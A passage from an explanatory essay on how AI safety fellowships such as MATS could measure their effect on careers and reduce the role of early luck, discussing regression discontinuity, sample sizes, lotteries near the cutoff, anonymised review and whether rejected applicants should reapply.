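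ML4Good, which runs short AI safety training programmes and wasn't among the 17, said the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment. That assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort. As of early December 2026, no programme seems to have published a study with a comparison group.

### Two ways to find out

The cheaper method is a regression discontinuity, like those used to study the Dutch and American grants. A programme would compare what the applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected were doing some time later.

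The auditor proposed counting who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. That may be slightly too soon for MATS. A three-month fellowship with a 12-month extension lasts 15 months, so at 18 months some fellows would have only just started looking for a job. Two years would be safer. The researchers should also record how long each person takes to find a first job, because MATS describes its main aim as getting people into the field faster. If fellows found jobs after six months and near misses after 18, a check at two years would show no difference between the groups, even though the fellowship had saved each fellow a year.

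Someone who doesn't know who was admitted should decide which jobs count as AI safety. Otherwise the same vague job title could count as a success for a former fellow and a failure for an applicant who was narrowly rejected. The programme should also publish its plan before looking at the results. It should get applicants' consent or find another lawful basis for using their data, since they applied for a place and didn't sign up for a study.

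Drawing lots among borderline applicants is a stronger method than comparing people just above and just below a cutoff, which requires researchers to assume that those people are alike. Suppose a programme has 30 places left and 60 applicants it can't rank. If it draws 30 names at random, only chance decides who gets in, so any large later difference between the two groups is probably due to the fellowship.

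Researchers ran a randomised trial with a waiting list for the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025), a course that teaches British civil servants to evaluate policies. In such a trial, some people take the course at once and the others take it later, so nobody misses out. This design would suit a fellowship that mainly wants to help people progress faster, but it couldn't measure lasting effects, because everyone would have had the training by the end.

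In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers, and 108 applicants accepted one, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. A trial should still compare everyone who got an offer with everyone who didn't, as in the example of a training programme in J-PAL's *July 2026 Global Monthly Newsletter*. People who decline may have had something better to do, so leaving them out would make the groups unequal again. Including them does make any effect harder to detect. If 86 percent accept and taking part raises people's chances by 12 points, the two groups will differ by only about 10.

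### How many people a study would need

Most AI safety fellowships are too small to measure their effects quickly. A standard approximation gives the smallest difference that a study can reliably find:

difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of people on each side of the line, and p is the share of all of them who later work in the field. The 2.8 is the sum of two conventional values. The first, 1.96, limits the chance of a false positive to 5 percent if the fellowship has no effect. The second, 0.84, gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of this size.

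Suppose there are 100 people on each side, and about 60 percent of them are in the field two years later. The smallest detectable difference is then 2.8 × √(0.48/100), or about 19 percentage points. To be detectable, the fellowship's effect would have to raise people's chances of being in the field from roughly 50 to 69 percent. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many people because of the square root in the formula.

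| People on each side | Smallest difference the study would reliably find |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points |
| 200 | 14 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,500 | 5 points |

Moving one in ten borderline applicants into the field would be a very good result for a fellowship, but a study comparing 100 narrowly accepted applicants with 100 narrowly rejected ones would fail to detect that effect about seven times in ten. If 65 percent of the accepted group and 55 percent of the rejected group ended up in the field, the plausible range for the effect would run from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 24. Critics could then say the programme had no significant effect, even though the study was too small to tell.

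MATS has rejected many applicants, but most weren't close to getting in. Its sixth to tenth cohorts drew 7,022 completed applications, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. If each cohort supplied 40 people just above the admission cutoff and 40 just below it, the five together would supply 200 on each side, enough to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. Including applicants further from the cutoff would enlarge the sample, but the comparison would start to measure ability again. Pooling several programmes' records would be safer, although the result would be an average that might describe none of them well.

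### Rejected applicants try elsewhere

Many people rejected by one fellowship get into another, which makes each programme's effect look smaller. If any good fellowship raises a person's chance of a career in AI safety from 50 to 70 percent, and half of those rejected by one programme join an equally good one, the rejected group will average 60 percent. The measured gap between accepted and rejected applicants will then be 10 points instead of 20, and detecting it will require four times as many people.

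The 10 points would correctly measure how much this programme adds when the others exist, which is what somebody deciding whether to fund it should want to know. But they would understate how much fellowships matter in general. Leaving out the rejected applicants who found another place wouldn't solve the problem, because they were probably stronger than the other rejected applicants, and removing them would create collider bias.

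People also reapply to the same programme. About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Someone like Ben could be a near miss in one cohort and a fellow in the next, so the researchers would have to classify him by his first result. Their study would then measure the effect of a first rejection on people who can reapply.

### Mentors don't share one cutoff

Regression discontinuity works best with a single ranking of applicants. MATS has never really had one, because mentors make the final choice and often depart from the central score. An applicant can be just below one mentor's cutoff and far below another's.

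Researchers could compare the last person a mentor chose in each stream with the first one left out, but most streams would provide only one or two pairs. The mentor may also have had a good reason for the choice, such as an impressive interview, that isn't reflected in any score. Researchers who relied on the central score alone would then mistake a strength the mentor had already noticed for an effect of the fellowship.

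Random selection would help here, and it needn't force anyone on a mentor. Each mentor could name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and the programme could pick one at random. MATS has about 100 mentors per cohort. If half of them did this for one place each, every cohort would add 50 people to both the selected and the unselected group. Each group would have 100 people after two cohorts and 400 after eight, which would take less than three years. Mentors who always have a clear favourite could opt out.

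Any comparison of borderline applicants leaves out the strongest ones. In the discussion of the audit, someone from ML4Good argued that it runs its programmes mainly for the best three participants, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined. The auditor, replying to a similar comment, argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Either could be right, because a first introduction may greatly help a gifted mathematician with no contacts in the field but add almost nothing for one who already knows several researchers.

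### When one person's job is another's rejection

Even a perfect trial could mislead people about whether fellowships enlarge the field. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 equally able applicants who were narrowly rejected are the only people competing for 40 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get about 20 jobs. With it, employers prefer the fellows, who get 30 jobs while the rejected applicants get 10. The trial would show a difference of 20 percentage points, although the number of people employed is still 40. Half of that difference comes from the fellows getting 10 more jobs, and half from the rejected applicants getting 10 fewer.

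The fellowship would then have tripled people's chances relative to equally able rivals, which would be striking evidence that early access shapes careers. A funder who wanted more AI safety researchers would still have the same number, though employers might have saved time by letting the fellowship do some of their screening.

If organisations leave jobs empty because they can't find good enough people, a fellowship that trains one adds a researcher to the field. If they already have many suitable applicants for each job, the fellowship mostly changes who gets hired. The audit cites an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships in 2026, which suggests that junior researchers, at least, are no longer scarce.

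Researchers can't settle this by following applicants alone, however many they follow, so they would also have to ask employers. The auditor suggested that when a manager hires a former fellow, researchers ask who the other finalists were and what the manager would have done if the fellow hadn't applied. Anthropic could do this especially easily because it runs a fellowship and hires many of the fellows.

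## What could reduce the role of early luck, and at what cost?

Programmes could reduce the role of early luck by encouraging narrowly rejected applicants to try again, assessing work before seeing who did it, and choosing by lottery among applicants they can't rank by merit. Research funders have tried hiding names and using lotteries, and the results suggest modest gains in fairness with little visible loss of quality. In AI safety, most of these remedies are still proposals, and each affects only some of the ways one success leads to another.

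### Keeping rejected applicants in the field

Applicants who narrowly miss a grant often stop applying, so the simplest remedy is to tell them how close they came. When RoRI announced the six-funder study, Vincent Traag suggested that funders do this, encourage highly ranked near misses to try again, and offer some of them bridge funding. Bol similarly suggested in a University of Amsterdam press release that funders invite near misses to apply for the next grant.

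In 2026, a rejected applicant collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, mostly AI safety programmes, and found that many sent the same letter to everyone they rejected. Nearly all invited people to reapply. Almost half recommended BlueDot, which doesn't much help applicants who have already taken its courses.

The applicant proposed sorting people into four groups: near misses, people who need more training, people who chose the wrong kind of programme, and people unlikely to fit even with training. A near miss would hear that they came close and should apply again, while someone better suited to policy would get a list of policy programmes. At a minimum, each programme would write one letter for near misses and another for people who need much more training.

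Some programmes already do more than this. ML4Good has seven versions of its letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach. One person who reached the last stage at MATS received long feedback on their work test, much of it written by a language model. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs in Washington, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop there and pays their expenses.

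Personal feedback takes staff time, and in some countries it could expose an organisation to legal claims. The applicant also suggested that programmes pass near misses to each other or share a database of rejected applicants, but doubted that programmes would trust each other's judgement. A database could also make early luck matter more, because if one selector labelled Ben a poor fit, every other programme might see it. Sharing only the names of near misses, with their consent, would avoid this.

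Nobody seems to have tested whether better rejection letters lead more people to reapply. A programme could test this by telling a random half of its near misses how close they came, then comparing how many in each half reapply. Some people would also need money for expenses such as rent to keep going.

### Judging work before names

Hiding names is the most direct way to prevent status effects in review. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, tried this in New Horizons, a scheme for speculative research. UKRI (2025) reports 1,203 applications and 133 awards in the first round. A panel ranked the proposals without names, then learned who the applicants were and judged whether they could deliver the work. This second step changed no rankings. The names may have added little useful information, or the panel may have been reluctant to change a ranking it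 had just agreed on.

Women, disabled people and ethnic minorities still won less often than other applicants, but the gaps tended to be smaller than in UKRI's ordinary grants in similar fields. UKRI's *EPSRC ‘New Horizons’ funding opportunities* (2025) reports some evidence of less ethnic bias, but the other reductions weren't statistically significant. The schemes also differed in other ways, so hiding names may not explain the smaller gaps. A three-year randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* avoided that problem and found less reviewer bias when authors' names were hidden, according to ScienceBlog's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*.

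Fellowships could follow the order used in New Horizons, with selectors scoring Ben's research plan or work test before reading his CV and references. Hiding names throughout the process would keep selectors from learning what mentors know about applicants, the information employers value most.

Work tests give people without contacts another way to stand out, as a few MATS applicants did with high coding scores. But a ten-hour unpaid test favours people with free time, so programmes that use long tests should pay applicants to take them.

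Bol also questioned whether funders should treat earlier grants as a sign of merit. A selector could instead ask Ana what she produced during an earlier fellowship and ignore the fellowship's name. That would keep most of the useful information and avoid counting one lucky decision repeatedly, but someone would have to read her work.

### Making contacts depend less on chance

Organisers can introduce newcomers to researchers instead of leaving them to meet by chance. At a career bootcamp in June 2026, a newcomer from Bangalore learned of opportunities they would otherwise have discovered much more slowly, but they found the momentum hard to sustain afterwards. They are now testing a project that offers structured introductions. This is one person's experience, and there seem to be no trials of such introductions in AI safety. Introductions also take senior people's time, since even a half-hour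 call with each of 60 narrowly rejected applicants takes 30 hours.

Standard mentor evaluations could make references from less famous mentors more useful. Suppose one mentor gives almost every fellow 9 out of 10 and another rarely gives more than 7. If both answer the same questions about every fellow, and employers can see each mentor's usual scores, an 8 from the second mentor will count for more than an 8 from the first. But mentors might inflate their scores once they know employers will see them. Standard evaluations also would not help Ben, who has no mentor, unless programmes offer short trial projects to people they turn down.

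### Drawing lots near the cutoff

Selectors often can't rank borderline applicants reliably. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes an Australian study that estimated what would have happened with different reviewers. Of the 620 applications that were funded, 59 percent would sometimes have been rejected. Only 9 percent of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time.

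The Swiss National Science Foundation introduced a lottery for borderline applicants to its junior fellowships. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to decide who should enter it. Their model adjusts for strict and lenient assessors, then estimates each proposal's rank and a range that has a 50 percent chance of containing the true rank. Proposals whose range crosses the funding line enter the lottery. Using a wider range would be more cautious about the ranking but would send more proposals into the lottery.

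A funder can use a lottery for just a small share of its awards. In spring 2020, Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation approved 149 research fellowships in the usual way and drew another 17, about a tenth of the total, by lot from 33 borderline applications, according to Research Professional News' *Alexander von Humboldt Foundation adopted randomised process for whittling down applications*.

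The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has gone further by drawing lots since 2022 among all small-grant applications that meet a quality threshold. About 60 percent meet it. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round. Researchers of Asian heritage submitted 13 percent of applications and won 11 percent of awards before the lottery, compared with 19 and 17 percent afterwards. The gap was two percentage points in both periods, so their share of awards rose mostly because they submitted a larger share of applications.

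Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships and estimated that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. That is good for access but lowers each applicant's chance of winning. In 2024–25, the Academy made 231 awards from 1,116 applications, a success rate of 21 percent. With 600 applications, the same number of awards would have given a success rate of 39 percent.

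The Academy's chief executive says in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that rejected applicants also accept the result more readily. This could matter for people like Ben, who would have less reason to doubt his ability if he knew he had lost a draw.

### Does choosing by lot lower quality?

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany compared projects chosen by a jury with projects chosen by lot. From 2017, its Experiment! programme had a jury pick the best 15 to 20 of each round's 80 to 120 shortlisted proposals. The foundation then put all the proposals the jury considered fundable into a lottery drum and drew the same number. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60 percent of the projects in each group produced publications. Women's share of awards rose from one in six to one in four, partly because the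 draw favoured early-career researchers, more of whom are women.

DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) adds that the two groups also had similar later funding and careers, and that no applicants complained. But the programme made only 183 grants, including those from before the lottery. Even if half had gone to each group, the true publication rates could plausibly have differed by 14 percentage points in either direction.

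Wang's own study gives a better idea of how much a wider lottery would lose in later citations. It covers 10,625 papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024, and examines which of them should have been accepted if there had been more room. If the conference had accepted 10 percent more papers, choosing them by average review score would have beaten a random draw by 6.6 percentile points in later citations. With 1 percent more, the gain would have been 10.7 points. Wang found citation records for only about 70 percent of the papers, but the results suggest that review scores still help predict citations among rejected papers. A draw among a few nearly tied applicants would lose much less than a draw among everyone rejected.

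Wang also tested the idea behind a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer accept a proposal that the others would reject. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than randomly chosen ones. This is a mild reason for caution about fellowships that let mentors overrule a central score, though a mentor may know things about an applicant that aren't reflected in the score.

Lotteries can also create new cutoffs. When everyone above a line has the same chance and everyone below it has none, a tiny difference in scores still matters a lot. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing designs. They propose making the chance rise steadily with the score. For example, a programme with two places might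 use this rule, treating results below 0 as 0 and above 1 as 1:

chance = 0.1 × score − 6.35

If four applicants for two places score 76, 69, 68 and 60, the first is certain to get in and the last is certain not to. Ana, with 69, has a 55 percent chance, and Ben, with 68, has a 45 percent chance. If Ben had scored one point more, the programme would adjust the rule slightly and each of them would have a 50 percent chance.

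### What lotteries leave unchanged

A lottery at the end of review can't help applicants whom reviewers have already ruled out. UKRI used one in an environmental science scheme that received 606 applications. The gaps in success rates between groups were about half as large as in earlier schemes, but the change could have been chance. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) shows that the draw happened to favour minority groups. A more typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 percentage points between white applicants and others, instead of 9. Even a lottery among all fundable proposals would have done little to close the gaps, because reviewers had scored a larger share of minority applicants' proposals as uncompetitive.

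In 2024, a German foundation for university teaching held a lottery before peer review. It drew 500 of 6,033 short outlines, asked only those applicants for full proposals, and funded 152. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that this cost €4.2 million in people's time, compared with €13.1 million if all interested applicants had written full proposals. Women's share of awards rose from 38 to about 47 percent, but the earlier system was first come, first served, so the rise is little evidence of how a lottery compares with ordinary peer review. Only 35 percent of applicants thought the lottery was the fairer approach. For a fellowship with scarce mentors, discarding over 90 percent of applicants before looking at their work would probably be too great a loss.

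The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* concluded that the evidence was too weak to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool. The unit, which studies how Britain funds research, also found in a trial that increasing the number of reviewers from three to nine raised the consistency of scores from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. This directly reduces the false precision of scores, but it triples the number of reviews. In the same trial, applicants reviewed each other's proposals, which shortened the process by about three months. Newcomers to AI safety may know too little to review each other's proposals well.

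A lottery gives Ana and Ben an equal chance of a fellowship, but only the winner gets the mentor, the money and the line on a CV, so the gap between them can still grow afterwards. To reduce that gap, a programme could publicly recognise everyone who qualified for the draw, so that whoever loses also has something to show employers.

### When to support the same people again

There is a good case for concentrating support on people who have already succeeded. Ana's mentor has watched her work, so backing her again is less risky than backing Ben. She also needs less supervision, and supervision is scarce.

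The case is stronger for people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. Suppose Ben needs a year of training before he is as productive as Ana is now. Over ten years he would produce 90 percent as much as she does, but over two years only half as much.

But a second opportunity often adds less than the first. Suppose that for someone suited to the work, a first fellowship adds 10 units of good research and a second adds 5, and that for anyone else neither adds anything. Selectors are 80 percent sure that Ana is suited to the work and 50 percent sure about Ben.

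| | Second place for Ana | First place for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Second place adds 5 units | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Same, but Ben needs extra supervision that costs 2 units | 4 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Second place lets Ana finish a major project and adds 12 units | 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 | 5 |

In the first row, Ben is the better choice even though selectors are less sure of him. He is no longer the better choice when supervision is scarce or when Ana is in the middle of something valuable.

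Some evidence from academic science points to diminishing returns. Wang describes a study of 165 grants that an NIH institute would normally have rejected but could fund because of a temporary budget increase. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the usual funding line. Bol has suggested giving smaller grants to more people.

In AI safety, the answer may depend on whether money or mentoring is scarcer. A 12-month MATS extension pays a fellow at least four times as much as the original programme. That is a strong argument for spreading the money across more people if money is scarcer, but a weaker one if mentoring is, because four newcomers could take up far more of mentors' time than one experienced fellow.

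### Should a rejected applicant try again?

A single rejection is weak evidence about ability when a programme has far more good applicants than places. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he is suited to AI safety research, and he applies to a fellowship that accepts 20 percent of suitable applicants and 2 percent of the others. After a rejection, he should lower his estimate only to 45 percent. If he learns that he narrowly missed, he should probably raise it, since unsuitable people rarely get that close.

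He learns more from repeated rejections. After five independent ones, his estimate should fall to about 27 percent. But if all five programmes rejected him for the same gap in his CV, he has learnt less about his ability and more about what to fix.

Applying also takes time. One fellowship with an acceptance rate of about 3.5 percent has published a calculator that weighs this cost against the possible benefits:

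value = chance of a place × (pay + other benefits − income given up) + £10 − cost of applying

The £10 stands for what the applicant learns by applying. In one of its examples, a professional with a 10 percent chance would give up £16,000 of income for £7,500 in pay and £10,000 in other benefits, such as contacts and the good they might do. The application takes three hours, which they value at £60 each:

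0.10 × (£7,500 + £10,000 − £16,000) + £10 − £180 = −£20

So they shouldn't apply. But if they could finish in two hours, the result would be +£40, and if they valued the other benefits at £11,000, it would be +£80 even with three hours' work. The answer therefore depends on the value of those benefits, which nobody can estimate to within £1,000. It also depends on their chance of a place, since at the average acceptance rate of 3.5 percent the result would be about −£118.

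One discouraged applicant objected that a few people probably have a good chance and most have almost none, so the average rate is a poor guide to any one person's chances. They added that the time could go into an application with better odds, and that repeated rejections are demoralising. The fellowship replied that people who hate applying can put a higher value on their time.

The calculator probably also overstates the good an applicant would do. If Ben gets a place, someone else loses it, so he should count only the difference between what he and that person would contribute. That difference is likely to be small near the cutoff. He would still gain pay, skills and contacts, which may be reason enough to apply.

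Reapplying can take less time than applying for the first time. If the professional could reuse most of the material and finish in an hour, the same calculation would give +£100. That assumes the chance is still 10 percent, which is most plausible if they narrowly missed or have new work to show. Otherwise, they might do better to spend the time on a small project first.
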